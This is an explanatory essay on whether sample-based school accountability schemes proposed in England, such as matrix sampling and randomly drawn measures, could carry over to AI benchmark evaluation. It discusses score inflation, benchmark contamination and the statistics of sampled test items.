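# Randomly sampled, unpublished test items: whether sample-based school accountability carries over to frontier AI evaluation

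## League tables, benchmarks and the idea of testing by sample

Sample-based accountability means judging schools by testing some of the pupils, or setting some of the possible questions, and inferring the results for the rest. Several English proposals would replace school league tables with it. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day, also compete on published scores and, like schools, can prepare for tests whose contents they know. Whether sampling would work for AI models depends on what the two kinds of test have in common, starting with who uses the results.

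### The tests and the people who act on them

SATs are England's national curriculum tests for primary schools. Every pupil in year 6, aged ten or eleven, takes them. The Education Hub's *KS2 SATs 2026* (2026), a government guide for parents, lists their purposes as measuring how schools perform and making sure children get the support they need at secondary school. The timetable in the Standards and Testing Agency's *2026 key stage 2 national curriculum tests* has six papers over four days in May, covering reading, mathematics, and grammar, punctuation and spelling. Teachers assess writing and science themselves and make separate arrangements for children working below the level of the tests.

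A school league table is a published ranking of schools. The government publishes each school's results online, and newspapers have long turned such figures into lists of the best and worst. The main figure is the percentage of pupils who reach the expected standard in reading, writing and mathematics together. According to the Department for Education's *Primary school accountability in 2025*, inspectors from Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, use the results as a starting point for discussion with school leaders. The department's regional directors also refer to them, and officials may use them to set criteria for extra funding. The guide warns against drawing conclusions from a single piece of data, and tells school leaders not to make a teacher's pay progression depend on the results of one group of pupils.

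These consequences for the school are the stakes of the test, and they need not be formal. In *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?*, Barker (2019) interviewed Daniel Koretz, a Harvard professor of education who has studied such tests for some thirty years. Koretz considers a test high-stakes as soon as teachers think its scores are what will matter for them.

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to represent a broader ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, adopts roughly this definition. Its example is GSM8K, which uses primary-school word problems to represent multi-step mathematical reasoning and gives credit for answers that exactly match the correct one. Other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, require a model to fix bugs in real software.

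A leaderboard is the equivalent of a league table and publicly ranks models by score. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, investors and journalists compare them. Bean and colleagues point out that benchmarks also guide research, because they help to determine which changes to a model count as improvements. Most leaderboards are not backed by an inspectorate, but they can affect sales, investment and reputation, and those stakes are enough to meet Koretz's criterion.

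### A test as a sample

An item is one question or task, with its scoring rule. The domain is everything the test is meant to represent, such as the primary mathematics curriculum or real software work. An item bank is the stock of items an examiner draws on to make a test. Almost all problems with test scores come from the gap between the items and the domain, which is easiest to see in a spelling test.

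Suppose that a pupil must learn 100 spellings and knows 50 of them. An examiner picks 20 of the 100 at random for a test. On average the pupil will know 10 of the 20, so a score of about 50% is likely, and someone who sees that score can reasonably conclude that the pupil knows about half the list. The standard error indicates how far a single draw is likely to stray from the average. Now suppose that the teacher finds out which 20 words are on the test and drills the pupil on them, and that 10 of them are new to the pupil. The pupil learns those 10, scores 100%, and now knows 60 of the 100 words. The score has risen by 50 percentage points, but the pupil knows only 10 more words. The pupil still knows 40 of the 80 words that were not on the test, and would score 12 out of 20 on average if the examiner drew a new sample.

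Dylan Wiliam, a British specialist in assessment, uses a version of this example with a bank of 1,000 words. In *How to think about assessment*, Wiliam (2020) draws the lesson that validity is a property of conclusions, not of tests. After the drilling, we can still validly conclude that the pupil can spell those 20 words, but not much about the other 80. The same problem can arise even if the teacher doesn't know the exact items. If every sum on an arithmetic test is set out in columns, a good score doesn't show whether the pupil can add the same numbers set out in a row.

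Some tests cover everything the tester wants to know about. A teacher who hands out 20 words on Monday and tests the same 20 on Friday wants to know only about those 20, at least for this week. Wiliam (2013), in *How Is Testing Supposed to Improve Schooling?*, borrows the term "literal test" for this case, and "representative test" for the far more common one in which the tester also wants to know about material the test left out. SATs and AI benchmarks are both representative tests. For example, the answers to the word problems in GSM8K are already published, so nobody needs a model to solve those particular problems.

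Koretz compares a representative test to an opinion poll, in which a pollster questions a small number of people to draw a conclusion about the electorate. Christodoulou (2014) relayed the analogy to English teachers in the Tes article *My conclusion is that exams are confusing*. To extend the analogy, a party that got hold of the pollster's list could win the poll by canvassing the people on it. The poll would then be worthless as a forecast, even though every answer was sincere.

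A poll also fails if the pollster only asks people who happen to be nearby, and AI benchmarks are weak on this point. Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks in their review used random sampling even in part. In 12.3%, the items came entirely from datasets that were readily to hand. One of their examples is the reuse of questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. The setters chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a score on those questions is a poor guide to how a model copes with awkward numbers. The sample is skewed even though no one has gamed the benchmark.

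### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The wider problem is that a measure gets worse when people start to use it to guide decisions. The two standard statements of this problem both date from the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, made one of them in *Problems of Monetary Management*, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1976 with the papers from a conference in Sydney. Goodhart's law is that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

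*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the law with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April correlate with weddings in June and, more loosely, with births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation would break down. The correlation was real, but it held only while nobody tried to use it to control births. The short form of the law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the auditing of British universities.

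Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, arrived at his law independently. Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that Goodhart was concerned with statistical inferences that fail when the rules change, while Campbell was concerned with people who exploit the measure. Campbell's law therefore also covers damage to the activity being measured, which Goodhart's does not. For example, a class that spends the spring on past papers loses a spring's teaching, whether or not its scores improve.

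Campbell's examples included a scheme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much each child's test score rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value once the scores became the goal. The economist Alison Wolf similarly said in a talk on assessment that people react to being measured.

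### Score inflation and contamination

Neither law quantifies the effect. In schools, the effect to measure is score inflation, the amount by which the rise in test scores exceeds the rise in mastery of the domain. In the spelling example, it is 40 percentage points.

Koretz described to Barker how he and his colleagues first measured score inflation, in a 1991 study. An American school district had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with a similar one, and mathematics scores at the end of third grade immediately fell by half a school year. Four years later they had returned to the old level. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classrooms, and scores on it had dropped by half a year. A harder new test could explain the first drop, but not why children who did well on the new test did badly on the old one. Part of what they had learned was specific to the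 test in use. Koretz says that there are few such studies in the United States but that they agree closely, and that several found gains on high-stakes tests three to six times as large as they should have been.

The usual cause is teaching to the test, meaning preparation aimed at the expected items or format rather than the domain. Koretz surveyed schools in Kentucky after the state introduced rewards and sanctions tied to scores. Almost three quarters of principals reported encouraging teachers "a great deal" to concentrate on material likely to be in the test, and the true share may be higher. Teachers can also coach pupils in tricks that work on one format, such as eliminating the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Both practices can work without a leak if next year's paper resembles last year's, which it often does because new papers are expensive to write.

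Leaked test items are a common worry with AI models. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone intending it, because developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, where published benchmarks also appear. Bean and colleagues report that 38.2% of the benchmarks in their review recycle material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which raises the chance that the items were already in a model's training data. Benchmark gaming is a broader term for raising a model's score by any means without a matching gain in its ability in the domain.

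Contamination invalidates the inference from sample to domain, as the teacher's drilling does, but it can be harder to spot. Scores in a school district inflate over years, and an early score is available for comparison. A contaminated model's score may already be inflated the first time anyone tests it. An evaluator can detect this only with items that are new to both the developer and the model.

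### Four separate choices

"Testing by sample" can refer to several decisions, and an examiner can take each of them without the others.

| Choice | SATs | A typical public AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits the test? | The whole year group | Any model that someone chooses to run on it |
| Which items? | The same papers for everyone, new each year | The same fixed set for every model |
| Does the examiner withhold the items? | Until the day of the test | No |
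| Whose result appears? | The pupil's, the school's and the country's | The model's, under its developer's name |

Sampling the examinees saves money and time, but on its own it does little to make the test less predictable. If one pupil in ten sat the present SATs, and nobody knew beforehand which ones, teachers would still have much the same reason to drill the whole class in the usual question types.

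Matrix sampling instead samples the items. Each pupil gets a different selection, so a class may cover all 100 spellings between them although each child writes only 20. The teacher could show pupils the full list beforehand without harming the test, because the only way to prepare for an unknown draw is to teach every word. This holds as long as the item bank covers the whole domain. No one can write out every possible question in primary mathematics, let alone software engineering, so a bank for such a domain is itself only a sample. A model might memorise that bank without learning the rest of the domain, so the bank has to stay unpublished even if items are drawn at random.

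Countries differ on whether to keep test items secret. Wiliam observes that most high-stakes tests in the United States stay secret after use, whereas in England candidates for school-leaving exams can get every past paper for their syllabus, and French newspapers discuss the baccalauréat questions the next day. He thinks this openness is good because it lets the public argue about what an exam should contain. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. Manheim notes that people infer what a hidden measure contains as results come in, and recommends using such a measure once and then changing it. For an item bank, the quantity to monitor is exposure, the share of the bank that examinees or developers have already seen. Manheim treats randomisation as a separate method that can discourage gaming even when everyone knows the possible components, though the people being judged may find it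 unfair.

Examiners can also choose whether to report results for each pupil, each school or the whole country, regardless of who sits the test. For its measure of progress between the ages of seven and eleven, the Department for Education calculates a score for each child only to average it into the school's, and tells schools not to share the child's score with parents. An examiner could go further and report only a national figure, in which case no head teacher would gain anything by preparing for the test.

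The school evidence is hard to interpret because a country that replaces a universal, published, school-by-school test with a sampled one usually changes several things at once. If teaching to the test then declines, the random draw may not be the cause. This matters a great deal for AI evaluation because some of those changes don't transfer. A model is a single examinee, so there is no class to sample from, and a leaderboard that left out the names of models and developers would be useless to a buyer. Only the random draw and the withholding of items carry over largely unchanged, so the question is how much those two measures reduce teaching to the test on their own.

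## The English proposals to judge schools from sampled pupils

Critics of SATs have proposed replacing them with sampled tests since at least 2001. Most complain that schools drill pupils for a test they can predict, but they disagree about whether each school should still get its own result. Some would test a sample of pupils in every school and still hold the school to account. Others would test a national sample and report no results for individual schools. Becky Allen, an education researcher, would keep judging each school but choose the measure at random.

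### Sampling inside every school

Wiliam made an early version of the proposal in *Level Best?*, a pamphlet for the Association of Teachers and Lecturers, a teaching union. According to a summary in the teachers' magazine Tes (2001), he argued that national tests at seven and eleven did not give accurate information about individual pupils or the country, and that teachers could raise scores without improving achievement. He wanted to replace the tests with teachers' own assessments. A random selection of pupils would take a large range of tests and tasks, and the results would be used to moderate the teachers' judgements, correcting those that were too generous or too harsh.

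Brooks and Tough (2006), in *Assessment and Testing*, developed this into a fuller plan for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive think tank. They started from signs that SATs results had risen faster than children's knowledge. Between 1995 and 2006, the share of eleven-year-olds reaching the expected level in the English test rose from 49% to 79%, while the share whose teachers placed them at that level rose only from 57% to 77%. They also cite Peter Tymms, who compared SATs results with independent measures for 1995 to 2000. Mathematics had improved about three quarters as fast on those measures as on the SATs, and reading less than half as fast.

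Brooks and Tough blame narrower teaching for most of the gap. That is plausible, but one of the studies they cite attributed at least half of the gains in English around 2000 to changes in the standard of the tests. A sampled test wouldn't fix that part of the problem, because examiners can set the pass mark too low on any test.

The proposals distinguish two kinds of teaching to the test. When teachers concentrate on the topics most likely to come up, they produce what the proposals call narrow learning. When they rehearse the form in which each topic usually appears, they produce shallow learning.

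A longer test would cover more of the curriculum, but IPPR thought lengthening the tests was hopeless as a remedy. It cited an estimate by Paul Black and Wiliam that a test would have to last more than 30 hours in each subject to place 90% of eleven-year-olds at the right level. However, *Independent Review of Key Stage 2 testing, assessment and accountability* (Bew, 2011), a review for the government, reports that Ofqual, the exams regulator, estimated that the 2010 tests placed 10% of pupils at the wrong level in mathematics and 15% in English. The ordinary mathematics tests therefore already met the 90% target without lasting 30 hours. This means the case for the IPPR plan rests more on how much of the curriculum the tests cover than on errors about individual children.

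The plan is a form of matrix sampling. Each child would sit a small number of tests, perhaps in only some subjects, and different children would sit different tests in the same subject. The results would be used to judge the school, not the child. League tables could continue. Brooks and Tough treat publication as a separate decision, and they expect that someone else would compile the tables if the government stopped publishing them. The stakes for the school would therefore stay roughly the same.

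Each child would still get a result, but it would come from the teacher, who has seen years of the child's work rather than an hour of it. Teachers in different schools apply different standards, so the test results would be used to rescale their marks. If a school's teachers judged that 75% of pupils had reached the expected level in mathematics, but the tests indicated 60%, the school's marks would be lowered to match the 60% figure. The teachers' ranking of pupils would stay the same. Brooks and Tough admit that they had not worked through the details, that the system would need years of piloting, and that timed tests would leave some room for narrow teaching. Varying the topics does little to prevent shallow learning if every test still follows the format of an exam paper.

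### Wiliam's scheme for one class

Wiliam returned to the idea in a 2022 Tes interview, *Dylan Wiliam's vision for fair and accurate assessment*, this time applying it to GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at sixteen. He used science as his example. The class of 24 pupils below is invented, but it uses his figures where he gives them.

In February the school sends the exam board the pupils' names, and in May the board sends each pupil a customised exam. Six pupils get biology, six chemistry, six physics, four a test of working together and two a test of practical work. The teacher can't know in advance who will get which, so, in Wiliam's words, "the only way to teach to the test is to teach each child everything." Coaching a pupil in biology alone would probably be wasted, since that pupil has only a one in four chance of being tested on it.

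The board marks the papers and tells the school only how many of each grade the class has earned, for example two 9s (the top grade), three 8s, six 7s, five 6s, four 5s, three 4s and one 3. The teacher then decides which pupil gets which grade, using the assessments made during the year. If Amina is the best scientist in the class but slept badly and wrote a paper worth a 7, the teacher can still give her a 9, and the 7 goes to someone else.

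A teacher who thinks five pupils deserve a 9 still has only two to give, so being generous cannot raise the class's grades overall. Wiliam expects such disagreements in both directions and wants the board to help teachers see whether they are being too soft or too harsh.

A pupil who is strong in biology and weak in physics may be average at science as a whole, but the scheme would give them a high or low grade depending on which paper they drew. Grades from 24 single-topic papers would therefore be more spread out than the pupils' real attainment in science, with too many 9s and too many 3s. The board would need to allow for this extra spread. It could do so if the papers were equally hard, and the class average would then be about right, but making a practical test and a physics paper equally hard would take separate work.

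Wiliam would keep the content of a test secret but let pupils know they are being tested, because he thinks assessing them without their knowledge is both unfair and misleading. He remembers teaching a boy called Leicester, a football captain who always called heads because he believed it came up more often than tails. In a mathematics lesson, Leicester knew to answer that the chance was 50%. Someone eavesdropping on him at a match would have concluded that he didn't know the right answer.

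He would also keep the stakes high, because he considers high-stakes tests fairer than the alternatives. He says that studies from many countries show these tests improving performance, even in skills outside the test, but that in every case the damage from narrowed teaching outweighs the gain. Customised exams are meant to keep the pressure while removing the reward for narrowing. Including practical and collaborative tasks also varies the format, which discourages shallow learning more than varying the written papers alone would.

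### A national sample with no school results

The other main approach is to remove the pressure. *High standards, not high stakes* (Moss, 2021), written for an expert panel of the British Educational Research Association (BERA), proposed abolishing SATs and school league tables. A new body, independent of ministers and answerable to Parliament, would choose a representative sample from the national pupil database. It would test those pupils at roughly ages seven, eleven and fourteen, following the same children over time, and send questionnaires to pupils, parents and teachers. The tests would go beyond literacy and numeracy. Schools would receive reports on the national findings and could compare themselves with others in similar circumstances, but no school would get an official score from the sample.

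BERA's panel would publish its tests and questionnaires once it had validated them. Schools could then give their own pupils items from the national bank and tell parents how their children were doing. The panel can publish items that are still in use because it relies mainly on low stakes, rather than secrecy, to discourage teaching to the test.

Even when stakes are low, scores could drift upwards without anyone trying to cheat. If thousands of schools use the published items in ordinary lessons, pupils in the sample will recognise some of them. To measure trends, the new body would have to keep writing fresh items or hold some back. Several people who gave evidence to Bew wanted a stricter arrangement, a secure sample test that would reuse the same questions every year. Some people would also still care about the national average, above all the minister responsible for schools, which is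 another reason Moss's insistence on freeing test design from political control makes sense.

Wyse, Bradbury and Trollope proposed a similar design in *Assessment for Children's Learning* (2022), written for the Independent Commission on Assessment in Primary Education. The National Education Union (NEU), which opposes SATs, paid for the commission. The commission wanted to monitor national standards through a representative sample of schools and pupils, and to separate the assessment of children clearly from school accountability. Children would take their main assessments in years 1 and 4, early enough for their primary teachers to act on the results. The commission also recommended "more supportive ways" of monitoring schools and a larger role for local authorities, but it did not say what would happen to a school that taught badly.

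Its timetable would also separate the effects of stakes and sampling more neatly than most reforms would. In the first year SATs would continue, but without results that anyone could turn into league tables. Officials would design the national sample that year, pilot it in the second, trial it in the third and replace SATs with it in the fourth. Schools would therefore have three years of SATs without league tables, and any decline in teaching to the test during that time could not be due to the random sample.

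Under Jeremy Corbyn, Labour promised to abolish SATs before it had settled on a replacement. Tes' *Labour could replace Sats with Pisa-style sampling* reported that one option was to test pupils in selected primary schools, modelled on PISA, an international survey of fifteen-year-olds. In 2023 an all-party parliamentary group recommended replacing SATs with pupil sampling. According to King's College London's *A fairer assessment system for England's primary and secondary schools* (2023), this would let schools compare their performance with others locally and nationally. A small national sample couldn't support such comparisons because it would miss most schools. The group's proposal would need either to sample pupils in every school or to have schools use the tests themselves, as BERA's does.

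### Choosing the measure by lottery

Allen's proposal instead draws the measures of school performance at random. *The ungameable game* (2019) opens with an imaginary ceremony at a London hotel in May 2024, shown live on television, where head teachers find out how the government will judge them that summer. A National Lottery machine holds 49 balls, each representing a way of measuring schools. Ministers, civil servants, unions and inspectors have all influenced the secret list of measures, but nobody controls which six balls come out.

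In Allen's example, two of the balls drawn require tests, one in arithmetic for three year groups and one in humanities, with each pupil randomly assigned history, geography or religious studies. The other four require a survey of pupils' activities, a count of teacher turnover over three years, a census of children who have left the school in the past year, and a written account of practical science. The rules for combining the data would also vary from year to year. Each school would see its results beside those of the 19 schools most like it, and the government would not publish a national ranking.

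Any one measure would have about a 12% chance of being chosen in a given year, and there are nearly 14 million possible sets of six. Some measures also cover past years, so a head who learns in May that staff turnover counts can do nothing about teachers who left two years ago. Allen argues that a trick that improves one measure almost always harms another, so schools would do best simply to provide a good education.

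"Ungameable" is still an overstatement, because heads could favour whichever measures were easiest to improve, and each draw would reveal part of the list. If the 49 measures never changed, schools would have seen about half of them after five years. Allen would add and remove measures over time, which would make them harder to predict but also make results harder to compare from year to year. She accepts this drawback. Ministers could no longer point to a rising figure, and parents, governors and newspapers would struggle to interpret the results. Head teachers who heard the idea tended to be horrified. She hopes that attaching smaller consequences to each measure would offset the extra stress, but doubts that any politician would adopt the system.

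In *GCSE reform*, Didau (2020) proposed a more moderate version, which he credits to his wife, Rosie Sisson. Schools would rank their pupils in every subject by Easter, and exam boards would then choose at random which pupils sat which exams. If the results broadly matched the ranking, the ranking would determine everyone's grades. If they didn't, the board would adjust it. This scheme selects pupils at random but not items, so it does less to discourage drilling than Wiliam's, and Didau expects schools to spend the two weeks' notice in "furious preparation" with the chosen pupils. He also worries that moving a pupil up for doing much better in the exam than in the ranking might be unfair to others who had no chance to sit it.

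### Parents, small schools, effort and bias

Parents want to know how their own child is doing, and many also want to compare schools. *Building a world-class curriculum for all* (2025), from the national Curriculum and Assessment Review, cites a survey in which 54% of parents of pupils in the first years of secondary school had found SATs results useful for following their child's progress, while 42% had not. Among parents of children eligible for free school meals, 62% found them useful. Brooks and Tough point to a trial with seven-year-olds in which parents generally preferred their own child not to take tests but still wanted to know how the school's pupils had done in them. Sampling within schools could come close to satisfying both wishes.

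A national sample would not give parents comparable results for the primary schools they are choosing between, though schools could use BERA's published items to report on each child. Parents couldn't use inspection grades instead, because Moss wants inspectors to stop grading schools repeatedly and concentrate on helping them improve.

Sampling saves less testing time in small schools, because each pupil must sit more tests for the school's result to be reliable. Brooks and Tough acknowledge this and reply that small schools' existing results also fluctuate from year to year. Didau would have every candidate sit the exam in subjects with few entries. These replies show that sampling need be no worse for small schools than the present system, but not that it would be better.

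Pupils may also not try hard on the tests, and if effort differed between schools, the results would partly measure motivation. In the IPPR plan, the school has a strong reason to want good results but the pupil has none. Brooks and Tough leave the size of this effect to further research. Wiliam's scheme gives pupils a weak reason to try. Amina's paper adds one grade to a pool of 24, and the teacher may give that grade to a classmate. Her own grade depends far more on what the teacher has seen during the year.

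The most serious objection concerns teachers' judgement, because most of the schemes that retain results for individual pupils rely on it. Wiliam himself describes an experiment in which researchers attached a child's photograph to copies of a piece of work and altered some of the photographs to make the child look overweight. Markers gave those copies a lower score. Bew cites research by Simon Burgess and Ellen Greaves, who estimated that replacing tests with teacher assessment would cut the share of pupils reaching the expected level by four to seven percentage points among ethnic minority pupils and three points among white pupils.

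Brooks and Tough reply that national results for seven-year-olds fell after the government moved to teacher assessment in 2004, so teachers had evidently not become too generous. But teachers can be strict on average and still favour some children over others. Their stronger reply is that test results would be used to correct the marks of any school that was too generous. This rescaling changes how many high marks a school can give, not which pupils get them. If Amina's teacher underrates her, the board's two 9s will go to other pupils and nothing in the class's results will look wrong. Wiliam answers that teacher assessment and external tests each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. That is true for the class as a whole, but for a single child it works only if someone also compares her test result with her grade.

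Teachers worry about workload more than the reformers do. In 1993 they boycotted an earlier system that required them to judge each child against 17 targets in science and 15 in mathematics. Mary Bousted of the NEU told Tes that teachers already assess constantly, and that their workload grows only when they must also do national assessments. Wiliam thinks schools should use whatever records help them to teach.

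### What the official reviews decided

Lord Bew's panel had the best opportunity to adopt sampling. The government set up its review partly because about a quarter of primary schools had boycotted SATs in 2010. Of the primary heads and teachers who answered the review's online question about comparing schools, 83% wanted the comparison based on schools' own assessments instead of the tests. When asked what most needed to change, 50% of respondents named league tables and 33% named the tests. But the education secretary had told the panel to treat external accountability as vital, so a scheme that produced no results for individual schools was unlikely to succeed.

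The panel recommended keeping externally marked tests in reading and mathematics and supported publishing schools' results. It hoped that publishing a wider range of figures, including three-year averages, would make it harder to rank schools on a single figure. It also recommended that teachers assess written composition, that a new test cover spelling, punctuation and grammar, and that the existing sample tests in science continue.

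Bew rejected using sample tests to check teacher assessment, arguing that the two rest on different evidence. A pupil who works at one level all year may do unusually well on the test and come out a level higher, without either result being wrong. This is a good reason not to overrule a teacher's view of one pupil, but a weaker objection to rescaling a whole school's marks, because good and bad days largely cancel out across a year group. Bew relies on the same cancelling when he defends SATs as a measure of schools. However, differences in what teachers and tests cover don't cancel out. If teachers assess speaking and the tests cover only reading, rescaling would penalise a school that teaches speaking unusually well.

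The panel also rejected sample tests for tracking national standards. It recognised their benefits but thought them poor value if every pupil was also tested. That objection does not apply to the later proposals from BERA and the NEU's commission, which would drop the universal tests and save the money spent on them. Neither of the panel's reasons concerns whether unpredictable items would discourage teaching to the test.

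The new grammar test later illustrated the problem. Many people who gave evidence to the 2025 Curriculum and Assessment Review, chaired by Becky Francis, said the test had led schools to spend too much time teaching grammatical terms in isolation. Pupils had not seen the questions, but teachers could predict what kind would appear. The review recommended an amended test with short writing tasks.

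Otherwise it found primary assessment to be "broadly working well" and kept SATs. It also recommended new diagnostic tests in English and mathematics for pupils aged twelve or thirteen, which would become compulsory if trials went well. It applied the low-stakes argument to these tests, recommending that the results be left out of published school data so that schools would not face undue pressure. It did not apply that argument to eleven-year-olds, whose SATs it considered important for holding primary schools to account.

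The UK government's *Government Response to the Curriculum and Assessment Review* (2025) accepted the changes to the grammar and writing assessments and ruled out any radical change to the shape of primary tests. When asked in Parliament a month later what thought her department had given to alternative models, the schools minister cited the review's verdict that the system generally worked well and mentioned no alternative (Gould, 2025, *Primary Education*). The NEU's general secretary, Daniel Kebede, complained in the union's *Final report of the independent Curriculum and Assessment Review* that schools would still have to teach to the test. The government opened a consultation on a new national curriculum on 30 November 2026. The Key's guide for school governors, *Curriculum and assessment review*, lists the consultation's subjects as the curriculum itself, new GCSE content, religious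 education and a measure of progress in secondary schools, with no mention of sampled tests. England therefore has several designs for judging schools from a sample of their pupils, but no results from using one.

School leaders have not united behind any of these designs either. IPPR, which published Brooks and Tough's plan twenty years ago, commissioned a survey of 215 senior primary teachers in May and June 2026. According to IPPR's *Less than one in 10 primary leaders want SATs kept* (2026), 7% wanted to keep SATs in their current form, 39% to reform them, 12% to replace them, and 40% to remove them without any other formal assessment in their place. With a sample of this size, the larger figures could easily be out by six or seven percentage points, so it is unclear whether reform or removal is more popular. Support for keeping SATs unchanged is clearly low. Supporters of sampling could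 have chosen either reform or replacement, so we can't tell from the poll how many there are. A test with unpredictable questions would not satisfy the 40% who want no formal assessment at the end of primary school. IPPR has not called for abolition and has promised recommendations before the end of the year.

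## What a random sample of items can estimate

The likely error in a sampled result depends on how many items and pupils the examiner samples, and on how much the items and pupils vary. A design that works well for a school with many pupils can therefore be pointless for a single AI model.

### One examinee, one draw

Suppose that an evaluator has a bank of $N$ items, and that a model would answer a proportion $p$ of them correctly. The evaluator draws $n$ items at random, never taking the same one twice, and records the proportion the model gets right. The results of all possible draws average out at exactly $p$, and their standard error (SE) is

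$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\times\sqrt{1-\frac{n}{N}}$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the variance of an item that scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It is largest when the model gets half the items right, and zero when it gets all or none of them right, because every draw then gives the same result. The second square root is the finite population correction, which falls to zero when $n=N$ because the sample then includes every item in the bank. The University of Auckland lecture notes *The Sample Proportion and the Central Limit Theorem* say we can ignore the correction when the sample is less than a tenth of the bank.

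For the pupil who knows 50 of 100 spellings, a random test of 20 words has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, or two words. If a model would get 70% of a bank of 10,000 items right, then with a test of 400 items the first square root is 0.0229 and the correction is 0.980, so the standard error is about 2.2 points. With 1,600 items, the standard error is 1.05 points. About 95% of draws give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which means between 65.6% and 74.4% for 400 items and between 67.9% and 72.1% for 1,600. In practice the evaluator doesn't know $p$ and uses the observed score instead.

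The size of the bank has very little effect on the precision of the estimate. Drawing 400 items from a bank of a million gives a standard error of 2.3 points, almost the same as from a bank of 10,000. An evaluator can therefore make the bank larger, and so harder to memorise, without setting longer tests.

The formula assumes that the evaluator draws items one at a time. Many reading tests attach several questions to one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34.

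### Sixty pupils and 300 items

Matrix sampling was designed for classes. *Matrix Sampling of Items in Large-Scale Assessments* (Childs and Jaciw, 2003) describes a hypothetical science test with 32 written questions that take ten minutes each and 16 multiple-choice questions that take two minutes each. A child would need almost six hours to finish it. If the examiner splits the items into four sets and gives each child one set at random, each child works for about an hour and a half, and the school's result still covers all 48 items. *The Estimation of Mean Achievement Scores for Schools by the Item-Sampling Technique* (Cahen, Romberg and Zwirner, 1968) had already described using this method to estimate school averages in mathematics.

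To see what the examiner gains, we can split the variation in scores into components, as in NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), teaching material from an American association of measurement specialists. Let $V_P$ be the variance between pupils in overall attainment, and $V_I$ the variance between items in difficulty. $V_R$, the residual, covers everything else, such as lucky guesses, or a child who is weak at science but happens to know about volcanoes. If $m$ pupils answer $k$ items each, and the school as a whole covers $L$ different items equally often, the standard error of the school's average is

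$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{V_P}{m}+\frac{V_I}{L}+\frac{V_R}{mk}}$$

Suppose that 60 pupils at a school answer 20 items each, and that the variance is 0.04 for pupils, 0.04 for items and 0.15 for the residual. The values are invented, but their sum of 0.23 is about right for a test on which pupils get 64% of the answers correct. The pupils give 1,200 answers in total, however the examiner distributes the items.

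| Contribution to the variance of the school's average | All pupils sit the same 20 items | Pupils share out 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 0.00067 | 0.00067 |
| Items | 0.00200 | 0.00013 |
| Residual | 0.00013 | 0.00013 |
| **Standard error** | **5.3 points** | **3.0 points** |

If all 60 pupils in a school answer the same 20 items, an unusually hard item lowers every score, and averaging over pupils does not remove the error. If the pupils instead answer 20 each from a set of 300, only four pupils answer each item, and the effects of hard and easy items largely cancel out.

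The change makes comparisons between individual pupils slightly less precise. Each child's score still depends on only 20 items, but two classmates' scores may now differ partly because one drew harder questions. The standard error of the gap between their scores rises from 12.2 to 13.8 points. *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs*, a chapter on the large surveys that use this method, accepts less precision for individuals in exchange for covering more content.

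Matrix sampling also helps less in a league table than in estimating one school's score, where it cuts the standard error from 5.3 to 3.0 points. If every school sits the same 20 items, their difficulty affects all schools alike and cancels out when we compare two of them. In the example, the standard error of the gap between two schools is 4.0 points whether both sit the same 20 items or both cover the same 300. Matrix sampling improves the ranking only if schools do unusually well or badly on particular items, as happens when they teach to the test. If these differences add a variance of 0.01, the standard error of the gap is 5.1 points with 20 items and 4.1 with 300.

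### Why small schools' results jump about

Covering more items does not reduce the first term in the formula, $V_P/m$, which depends on the number of pupils tested. In a school with only 15 pupils, that term alone gives a standard error of 5.2 points, even if every pupil answers the whole bank. Testing only eight of them raises the standard error to 7.1 points.

Bew published schools' average year-to-year change, up or down, in the percentage of pupils reaching level 4 between 2005 and 2010. Level 4 was the expected level at the time.

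| Pupils in the year group | English, annual | English, three-year average | Mathematics, annual | Mathematics, three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 16 | 13.20 | 4.92 | 14.34 | 5.33 |
| 16–30 | 9.75 | 3.43 | 10.14 | 3.75 |
| 31–60 | 8.12 | 2.85 | 8.26 | 3.17 |
| More than 60 | 6.26 | 2.22 | 6.36 | 2.46 |
| All schools | 9.30 | 3.31 | 9.69 | 3.63 |

Chance could account for most of this movement. If 80% of a school's pupils reach the level in the long run, and each year group is a random draw, the result for a group of 23 pupils would change by an average of 9.4 points a year with no change in the teaching. The observed change in English for schools of about that size was 9.75 points. With 45 pupils, chance would produce a change of 6.7 points, compared with an observed 8.12, so real changes in teaching or intake could explain slightly more of the movement.

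The three-year averages that Bew recommended reduce year-to-year movement by almost two thirds. Much of that reduction comes from overlap. Consecutive averages share two of their three years, so the change between them is a third of the difference between the year added and the year dropped. The standard error of the average falls by about 42%, which is useful, but a parent who sees a steady line may think the school's result is more certain than it is.

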